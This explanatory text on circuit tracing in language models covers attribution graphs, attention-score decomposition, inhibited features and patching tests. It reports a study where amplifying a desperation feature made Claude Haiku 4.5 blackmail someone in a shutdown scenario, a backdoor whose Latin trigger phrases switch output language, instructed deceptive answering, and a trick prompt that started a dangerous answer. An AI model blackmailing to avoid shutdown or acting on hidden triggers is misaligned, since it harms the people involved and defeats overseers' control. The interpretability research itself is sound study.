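| Q | 0.3 | 2, only where T is 4 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| R | 0.3 | 2, only where T is 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| S | 0.02 | 30 on every token | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| N | −2 | 1, on three tokens where it keeps T off | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove P, which looks important by virtual weight but never contributes to T's activity. TWERA also separates Q from R. For the feature that promotes games, sorting by TWERA gave many more connections that made sense. A second game-naming feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out.

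S shows one of the distortions. It has the smallest virtual weight but the highest TWERA because it is so strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues found many real connections with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values. The weighting therefore removes interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on the dataset used to measure joint activity. A feature for hex codes would have different top connections in a dataset of novels than in one of web pages.

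The treatment of inhibition is a more serious problem. N has the strongest connection in the table, yet both measures give it zero because T is off whenever N is active. Suppose T's pre-activation would be 1.5 without N. N adds −2, which lowers the pre-activation to −0.5, so T's activation is 0. The more reliably N switches T off, the less often the two are active together, and the weaker the connection appears.

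Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing the target's actual activation with the activation it would have without the connection:

effect on t = f(h) − f(h − contribution of s)

Here h is t's pre-activation and f is its activation function. For N, this gives f(−0.5) − f(1.5) = −1.5. Understanding a feature that is strongly active on line breaks in code required such a measure. Attention gives the feature similar input on line breaks and other whitespace. Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens cancel this input, keeping the feature mostly off except at line breaks. Its most useful incoming weights are therefore inhibitory, and a measure based on joint activity would largely miss them.

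ERA and TWERA also leave out everything that passes through attention heads. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features are active on the word "Analytics", while "say _A" is active several tokens later. Attention carries the signal between them, so neither measure counts it. TWERA can therefore describe only a feature's effects at its own position.

Better weighting still wouldn't reduce a model to a small, fixed circuit. Turner and colleagues expanded their model of 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one changed the output probabilities. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect hardly raised the loss. But almost half of the weights in a random sample improved predictions on average. Although most of those improvements were tiny, keeping every helpful weight would leave tens of millions to interpret, even in this one-layer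 model.

### Predicting which feature will change the answer

Anthropic's researchers tested whether lists of downstream features, ranked by TWERA, help identify features that affect the output. They collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, with different information each time. The researchers also varied the order of the candidates so that the correct one appeared twice in each position.

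They scored each ranking by the position of the correct feature:

normalised rank = (position − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the correct feature came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and directly favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
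| All three | 0.355 |

The rankings were barely better than chance with examples alone. Adding downstream features helped much more than adding output tokens, but the task remained difficult. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.8, and a score of 0.355 to an average position of 2.4.

The test was also small, with only ten groups. If the correct feature moved from last to first place in one group, the average would fall by about 0.1, roughly the whole improvement from the first row to the last. The researchers also chose features that looked alike and made sure that exactly one in each group worked, so activating examples may be more informative for features in general. They describe the results as preliminary.

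The method was also applied to features related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail when forced to a high value, but not that it would do so at the values it normally takes.

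### Activity, output and control

These cases involve three questions that are easy to confuse. Each needs its own measurement, and a feature can have any combination of answers.

| Question | Measurement | Green feature A, grass question | "Analytics" features, acronym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature active? | Its activation on the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Does it write to the output? | Its direct contribution to the logits | Yes, it favours "green" tokens | Partly, but it acts mostly through other features |
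| Does changing it change the output? | Suppressing or amplifying it | No | Yes |

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how features differ across the layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens it most directly favours. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of the listed tokens.

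Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it didn't make the model write about that concept. At extreme values, the model only repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature with an output score of 0.81 produced fluent sentences about hair. Removing features with low output scores made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

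Middle-layer features scored low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features may have intermediate roles, as one would expect of features that act mainly by activating others. A low output score doesn't make such a feature unimportant, because the score counts only the tokens that the feature favours directly, on a prompt that may lack the context its downstream features need. Although the output score is good for choosing features for steering, it is a poor way to find the upstream parts of a circuit.

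### Late features that give no control

A feature near the output can also have a high attribution score without controlling the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Forensics*, using models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger in the prompt switches on. The models normally continue English text in English, but they switch to French after one three-word Latin phrase and to German after another. Earlier work on the French trigger found that attention heads combine its parts at its last token. The signal then travels through the residual stream to the last MLP layer, which raises the logits of French words.

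Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model and chose features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text. In the last layer, numbered 31, they examined three features by multiplying each activation by its gradient, with the difference between French and English logits as the metric. The features ranked among the layer's top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. Interventions gave a very different picture:

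| Features | Prompts continued in French when one feature was amplified without the trigger | Triggered prompts continued in French, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 | At most 3% | 71% before, 77% after |
| Layer 15 | 89% | 82% before, 3% after |

By layer 31, the model has already turned the trigger's signal into a preference for French words. Antoun and colleagues interpret the late features as signs of that preference. Removing three of them leaves the rest of the preference in place. At layer 15, the model has not yet converted the signal, so removing it there prevents the later steps.

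The comparison has limits. A feature in the top 20 has a high score relative to others in its layer, but its effect may still be small. The attribution also covered only the next token, while the interventions measured the language of up to 64 new tokens. Because the researchers selected features that respond to the trigger, other features in layer 31 might control the language more strongly. The layer 15 result also depends on the dictionary. With a larger SAE trained on the same layer, amplifying a feature produced French on at most 4 per cent of prompts, although ablation still had a strong effect.

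Position in the network wasn't the only factor in how strongly a feature affected the response. In layer 15, some features of the attention and MLP outputs detected the French trigger perfectly, yet amplifying them produced French on at most 2 per cent of prompts, and ablating them lowered the rate of French responses by at most 2 percentage points. This is probably because each of these outputs is only one term in the residual stream, which already contains the signal from earlier layers.

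Amplifying a feature can also lead to a different conclusion about its role than ablating it. For the German trigger, ablating the selected layer 15 features in the residual stream reduced German continuations from 92 per cent to zero, but amplifying them without the trigger never produced German. Less than 1 per cent of the models' training data was German, so one feature may not be enough to start German text, even though the triggered behaviour depends on it.

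### Readable features that don't drive the answer

Researchers often look for information inside a model by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False".

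They ranked the SAE features of one layer in two ways, by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to the feature. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. They then ablated features from both rankings, features that only the probe ranked highly, and random features. Over five runs with 23 features in each set, this changed the following share of answers:

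| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 5.9% |
| Random | 1.0% |

Ablating 54 shared features changed 27 per cent of the answers. The features that only the probe ranked highly affected the probe's output much more than the shared features did, so they were important for reading the information but less so for the model's answer. The ablations did not make the model more honest. In one test, ablating shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

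Some of the gap came from how the researchers ranked the features. A feature's direction can match the probe's even if the feature is rarely active, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by activation as well as direction, ablating the top 16 changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction. Showing that the model uses a feature still requires an intervention, even if the feature is active.

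Even a feature that responds to only one concept may affect others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were sensitive to just one of these concepts. But when the researchers steered the feature that best matched a concept, the other concepts often changed too. A feature's effects depend on the downstream components that take it as input, as well as on what activates it.

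## Influence through attention patterns and through features that stay silent

An attribution graph shows what active features contribute to one another, but it omits two other kinds of influence. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show how a feature changes which positions an attention head reads. A feature can also keep another feature inactive, and inactive features don't appear in the graph.

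### Correct graphs that miss the explanation

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed, "Sally" features on the earlier token have direct edges to features for saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they only show that the model said "Sally" because the word was in the prompt. Induction heads, which attend from the second "Aunt" to the word after the first, probably helped the model choose that word. "Aunt" therefore matters mainly through the attention pattern, and the graph omits that influence.

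The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter "B" and to a feature on the tokens after it, but it didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to such questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

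Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. In one case, a trick prompt got Haiku to start answering a dangerous request, but the model stopped after one sentence with "However, I cannot". When Anthropic researchers set its "new sentence" features to zero, the model mostly refused outright if they froze attention patterns, but kept complying if they let the patterns change.

### Dividing an attention score among pairs of features

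A head's attention score for a position depends on the residual vector at the current position (the query side) and the one at the position it might read (the key side). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of SAE features and multiply out the product:

attention score = sum over i and j of (aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

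wᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ

Here i indexes the features at the query position and j indexes those at the key position. The a's are activations, the v's are feature vectors, and W_QK is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The term wᵢⱼ is the attention counterpart of a virtual weight. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, it depends only on learned weights if normalisation is held fixed.

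For an invented example, suppose the text also mentions someone called Tom. On the second "Aunt", a feature for aunts and uncles has an activation of 2, and the query side also has a constant term of 1. The activations on the key side are in brackets:

| Query side | Key side | w | Score for "Sally" | Score for "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunts and uncles (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3 on "Sally", 0 on "Tom") | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
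| Constant (1) | First name (2 on both) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 1 |

If these are the only two positions, the softmax gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.95 and "Tom" 0.05. Suppose a "Sally" feature would contribute 4 to a "say Sally" feature if the head attended only to "Sally". Its edge weight in the frozen graph is then 4 × 0.95 = 3.8.

Suppose also that the head copies nothing useful from the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, so that feature has no edge to "say Sally". Removing it still lowers the score for "Sally" to 1, the attention weight to 0.5, and the contribution of the "Sally" feature to 2. Removing the query-side feature for aunts and uncles has the same effect. The 3 points in the table therefore come from the two features together, and there is no obvious way to split the points between them.

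The constant and the first-name feature add 1 to both scores, so they don't affect the choice between "Sally" and "Tom". So a large contribution to a score may have no effect on the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determine which position gets the attention.

### Finding the heads that carry an edge

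Before explaining a head's attention, researchers need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each head's share of an edge from s to t, which they call its *head loading*, is then

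head loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜᵀ O V vₛ) × attention weight

where O V is the fixed linear map that determines what the head copies.

Without transcoders, edges through MLP layers are again gradient estimates, which may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs with learned features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

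### What directs attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally". Their attention scores reflect tendencies to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads used them to compute attention, which left unchanged what the heads could copy from "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

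Other heads have already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. They attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", mainly because "first name" features on the query side interact with features for titles before names on the key side. The features on the first "Aunt" therefore influence the answer by helping to activate features on "Sally" that later attract attention from the second "Aunt".

Several pairs of features can contribute to the same attention pattern. When a prompt introduces an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", one pair matches "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and another matches features for names of aunts and uncles on both the query and key sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-name feature, contribute little.

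For the multiple-choice question, the heads' scores came from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the constant on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. They also interacted with features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due, which strengthened the tendency. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for the question itself and for 1945 as the end of the war, but error nodes hid the details.

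The case of the yellow banana was more surprising. Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One would expect the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana":

| | "Concordance" heads | "Discordance" heads |
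|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red and banana | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| What the heads activate | "Plausible properties of things" | "Discordant statements" |

Fairly similar features on "banana" contributed to both answers, so a graph with frozen attention would reveal little about why the answers differ. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' query input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had first computed the sum.

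### Many pairs, many heads

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. With 200 features active at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs for every two positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest, which works when a few pairs dominate but can miss many small contributions.

Several attention heads can also share a task. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get clear effects in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads. They suspect the extra heads were needed to counter self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to a position when an earlier one stops.

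Ameisen and colleagues raised a more difficult possibility, *attention superposition*, in which a behaviour exists only across several heads, so studying any one of them is misleading. As of May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They did find the reverse, a single head with several unrelated functions. It links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text.

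In ordinary text, none of the top examples for the case-study head that selects the "correct answer" were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, such as the right sentiment label or the speaker whose turn is next. A description of a head based on one prompt can therefore be accurate for that prompt but much too narrow.

The tokens alone don't explain a head's attention either. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The feature pair that added most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had written the Zambia feature onto "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong to it. When Luger and colleagues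 replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Taking the competition between tokens into account

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the attention weight itself instead of the score before the softmax. Their method, ACC++, needs neither transcoders nor a second prompt:

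1. Choose a head and the two positions it links.
2. Split the residual vector into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions that the head's query and key weights read.
3. Use integrated gradients to rank the resulting signals by their effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat for the attention heads that sent those signals.

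A signal that raises all the attention scores equally receives no attribution, because it doesn't change the attention weights. For the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version that used a linear approximation of attention.

The circuits are small, but their signals are often hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than it fitted random text. The share was 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and only 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The signals still showed differences that a list of heads would miss. When Franco and colleagues ran the task in several languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

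Researchers who have a guess about what a head matches can test it directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared keys that match the query in one property with keys that don't, and took the difference as the part of the head's input that represents that property. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts that put objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held the jam. Some heads found the box partly by the object's identity and partly by its place in the order. Swapping both kinds of information between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while swapping only one kind moved less.

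Lee and colleagues then divided each attention score into a part for identity, a part for order and an unexplained remainder, which shows how much the proposed explanation leaves out. But their method can only find properties that someone has thought to test, and if the two properties overlap, the split depends on which one they remove first.

Other groups build attention into the graph from the start. Bushnaq and colleagues write the full attention score as a sum over pairs of weight subcomponents, so a reader can sum chosen pairs to see the pattern they produce. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with many small learned heads, only a few of which are active at a time. A team at Fudan University has combined these heads with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets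 users compute such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

The small heads make it clearer what information moves, because each one writes in a single direction. They help less in explaining why it moves, because each keeps as many query and key dimensions as an original head. Luger and colleagues kept the full number because performance fell noticeably with fewer. They add that a behaviour such as copying, which writes in many directions, is split across many of these heads even if it is one mechanism.

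### Training a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of the method. They add a gate, either open or closed, to every link between two positions in a head, then continue training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty weakens whenever the model's loss rises above a set target. Afterwards, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44 per cent, with only slightly higher losses. On one H100 GPU, the training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo.

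Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2 to measure the effect on attribution, then calculated how much of each edge between features depended on each attention head. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between positions to account for 90 per cent of an edge. Computing these contributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed link contributes exactly zero.

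In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the logit for "small". Five heads carried 80 per cent of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what determined their attention. Features for text in quotation marks or brackets mainly shaped the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys.

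Kamath and colleagues had studied a similar French prompt, which Haiku completes with "grand" as the opposite of "petit". Haiku's "opposite" features acted on the query side, and suppressing them made it predict synonyms of "petit". Both models use "opposite" features to direct attention, but in different ways.

The sparse model's circuits are a limited guide to those of the original. On two standard tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. Individual attention links overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Sparse training therefore produces a model that is easier to trace, but it is less suitable for explaining a model already in use.

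### Why "can't answer" features disappear from the graph

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it has no record of such a person. Anthropic researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so the model declines to answer by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

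A full explanation of "Basketball" therefore has to include features that are off. A simplified version has one "can't answer" feature, C, and one "known entity" feature, K:

C = ReLU(3 − K)

| Question about | K | Sum inside the ReLU | C | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 3 | 3 | C, but not K |
| Michael Jordan | 4 | −1 | 0 | K, but not C |

Neither graph can show the connection from K to C, because each contains only one of the two features. The real graphs from Haiku were a little more informative, because some of the "can't answer" features stayed weakly active in the Jordan prompt. But a graph of active features shows less of the suppression as the suppression becomes more complete.

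Gradients have the same problem. Suppose each unit of C raises the refusal logit by 1. In the Jordan prompt, removing K would switch C on and raise this logit by 3. But a small change in K leaves C at zero, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives K a score of zero.

Starting from the other prompt solves this. In the Batkin prompt C is on, so the gradient with respect to K is −1 even though K is inactive. Patching in K's value from the Jordan prompt gives an estimate of −1 × 4 = −4. The true change is −3, since C can't fall below zero, so the estimate is too large in magnitude but still shows the connection. Averaging the gradient as K falls from 4 to 0 in the Jordan prompt and multiplying by the change in K also works, and gives exactly 3.

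Measures based on joint activity, such as TWERA, also miss the connection, because K and C are never active together.

### Finding features that could have been active

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" circuit by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking at features active in at least one of the two. Once they suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph as a target. The sum inside its ReLU still has a definite value, so they can compute its incoming edges as usual. In the example, this would show K's contribution of −4 to C.

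Interventions mostly supported the circuit. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made its answer sound uncertain. But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because activating "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt didn't produce a refusal, and other interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations.

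Inhibition between features helped explain an error by Haiku. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't know an answer. Strongly suppressing the "known entity" features eventually made the model decline to answer.

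Comparing prompts only works if someone can guess which comparison will switch the inactive feature on. There are tens of millions of inactive features, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest avoiding the guess by ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The experiment ablated 120 features one by one, measured the effect on later features across 200 cells, and found 52,116 connections that were large and consistent. In about 20 per cent of them, the later feature became more active, which the paper interprets as release from suppression. These increases are total effects, so they may have passed through intermediate features.

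Removing one feature at a time can also miss suppression that comes from more than one source. In Haiku, both "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features. If each group is strong enough to keep them silent by itself, removing only one group changes nothing, and the search would find no connection from either.

Suppression also matters when changing what a model produces. *DifFRACT* traced negative connections in image generators and found that replacing one concept with another required changing both the features for the existing concept and the features suppressing its replacement.

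## Testing traced circuits against the model

Even the connections an attribution graph shows may be inaccurate. The graph describes a local replacement model, which reproduces the real model's output exactly on one prompt but may reach it by different steps.

Suppose that the properties P and Q have the same value in every text in a transcoder's training data. If one part of the model computes 2P, a transcoder that computes P + Q reproduces its output without error on that data. The graph then attributes the result equally to P and Q and predicts that removing Q would halve it, but removing Q from the model would change nothing. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for the extent to which the transcoder and the model respond alike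 to a change, and they test it by making changes in the model.

### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is hard to change cleanly because it writes to many layers. Subtracting its decoder vector at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the MLP output in layer 2 and 0.5 to the MLP output in layer 3, and that layer 3 produces its 0.5 in response to layer 2's output. Removing the layer 2 contribution then also lowers layer 3's output by 0.5. Subtracting the feature's layer 3 contribution removes another 0.5, for a total change of 2 instead of 1.5. The excess can become large over many layers.

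*Constrained patching* avoids this by working out the altered MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature and a range of layers in which to apply it.
3. For each layer in the range, multiply the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the saved MLP output.
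4. Run the model again with these MLP outputs in place and the attention patterns frozen. Let the MLP layers after the range recompute.
5. Compare the later features and the logits with their values in the ordinary run.

The MLP layers inside the range can't respond to one another, so each contribution counts once. But as the acronym example showed, this also blocks knock-on effects within the range. If the range covered every layer, the test would show nothing about how the model reacts.

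In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can have the predicted effect, but it biases the results towards confirming the graph.

### Iterative patching

*Iterative patching* lets the features inside the range respond:

1. Change the feature and add its altered contribution to the residual stream.
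2. Compute the transcoder features of the next layer from the altered stream.
3. Use their new activations to compute that layer's MLP output, and continue to the following layer.
4. At the end of the range, put the resulting residual stream into the real model and let the remaining layers run.

This captures knock-on effects within the range, including effects from previously inactive features. However, the transcoder computes these effects, so inside the range the experiment shows what the replacement model would do. Each round of encoding and decoding also adds errors, which can build up. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph.

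### Why the first edge proves little

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit. If a researcher suppresses A with constrained patching and B weakens, this does little to confirm the graph, because B was almost certain to weaken.

The weight of the edge from A to B comes from carrying A's decoder vectors through the frozen attention layers to B's encoder vector. The patch removes the same decoder vectors from the residual stream, with the same attention patterns, and the researcher measures B with the same encoder vector. If the edge has a weight of 1.8 and the patched range of layers ends where B reads the residual stream, setting A to zero is guaranteed to lower the sum inside B by about 1.8, whatever the model's own MLP layers do.

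Measuring C tests the graph because the change in B can reach C only through the model's own MLP layers, which may not respond as the transcoder predicts. If C and the logit also fall, the experiment supports the graph as a description of the model.

Several predictions of this kind came from the graph for "36 + 59" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that graph, one route computes the last digit of the sum, and others compute its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the last-digit features for either number, later features on the last-digit route became weaker, while those for the approximate size changed little. When they suppressed the features for approximate size, later features on those routes became weaker and the last-digit features changed little.

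The answers themselves were harder to predict. When the feature group for a number ending in 6 was suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it kept the approximate size but took the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the group for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supported the separation into routes but did not show exactly how they combine.

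### Negative and enlarged activations

Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a feature to zero, the natural way to remove it, often had too little effect to change the model's answer. They frequently had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal value instead. When they added a feature from another prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets.

The researchers suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features have the roles that the graph gives them. One possible reason is that many features in a graph have similar roles, so suppressing a few leaves the others in place. Error nodes may also carry some of the same information. A constrained patch applies only to a limited range of layers, so it is hard to measure a feature's entire effect. Inactive components may also switch on and compensate.

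In a hypothetical example, a downstream feature has a threshold of 2 and receives an input of 5 from a group of features the researcher has identified and another 5 from other features. Setting the group to zero leaves an input of 5, so the feature stays active. Setting the group to −1 times its normal values brings the input to 0 and switches the feature off. The second experiment shows that the group excites the feature, but it doesn't show that the group was necessary, because it removes twice as much input as the group supplied.

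Strong steering is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. If a graph predicts that a feature supplies most of the input to a later one, experiments should test the feature at zero as well as at −5.

### The same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test that didn't depend on choosing an interesting circuit. They made the same change in the 18-layer research model and in its local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the ordinary activations from the altered ones and compared the differences between the two models.

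Researchers tried three kinds of change at single token positions: adding a random vector to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and altering an upstream feature. They consider altering an upstream feature closest to what happens in ordinary use. A random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, and an encoder vector points in a direction to which the replacement model is especially sensitive.

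One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, while the error also depends on size. Two responses of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have a normalised error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with a replacement model whose responses are about the right size and roughly in the right direction.

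Both measures got worse over further layers, much more so for the size of the response than for its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalisation is the cause. The real model rescales the residual vector after a change, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old value.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, but their predictions of the direction of a change were slightly worse, and their predictions of its size worsened more. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't by itself show that a transcoder has learned the model's mechanisms.

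Cross-layer transcoders were not clearly better than ordinary ones at predicting the direction of a change's effects. Ordinary transcoders had a smaller normalised error one layer after the change, although in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. Errors may grow more slowly in cross-layer transcoders because a feature can reach a distant layer in one step, so fewer errors accumulate.

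These results matter most for upstream features, because more layers lie between them and the output. If each layer independently added as much error as the first, the cosine after four layers would be 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Real errors may not be independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, a chain of several plausible edges deserves much less confidence than any single edge in it.

One remedy is to test a long chain from A through B and C to the output in pieces. Researchers can change A and measure features shortly after B, then change B and measure features shortly after C. Each experiment then covers a distance over which the replacement model predicts reasonably well. A final experiment should still change A and measure the output, because other routes may cancel an effect that the separate experiments seem to confirm.

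The steering experiments in the case studies were more successful than one might expect from these measurements, but they were also less demanding tests. They usually changed whole groups of features by large amounts and checked only whether later groups and logits went up or down.

### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Another way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains. This uses the real model, but the score depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to treat token positions separately. The seven earlier studies they compared each combined these choices differently.

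Miller and colleagues' main example was the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87 per cent, which they measured by replacing attention heads outside the circuit with average values. This left every connection between the remaining heads intact, including many outside the proposed circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the average score rose to about 150 per cent. With only its proposed connections, the circuit therefore favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which suggests that it omits connections that weaken this preference.

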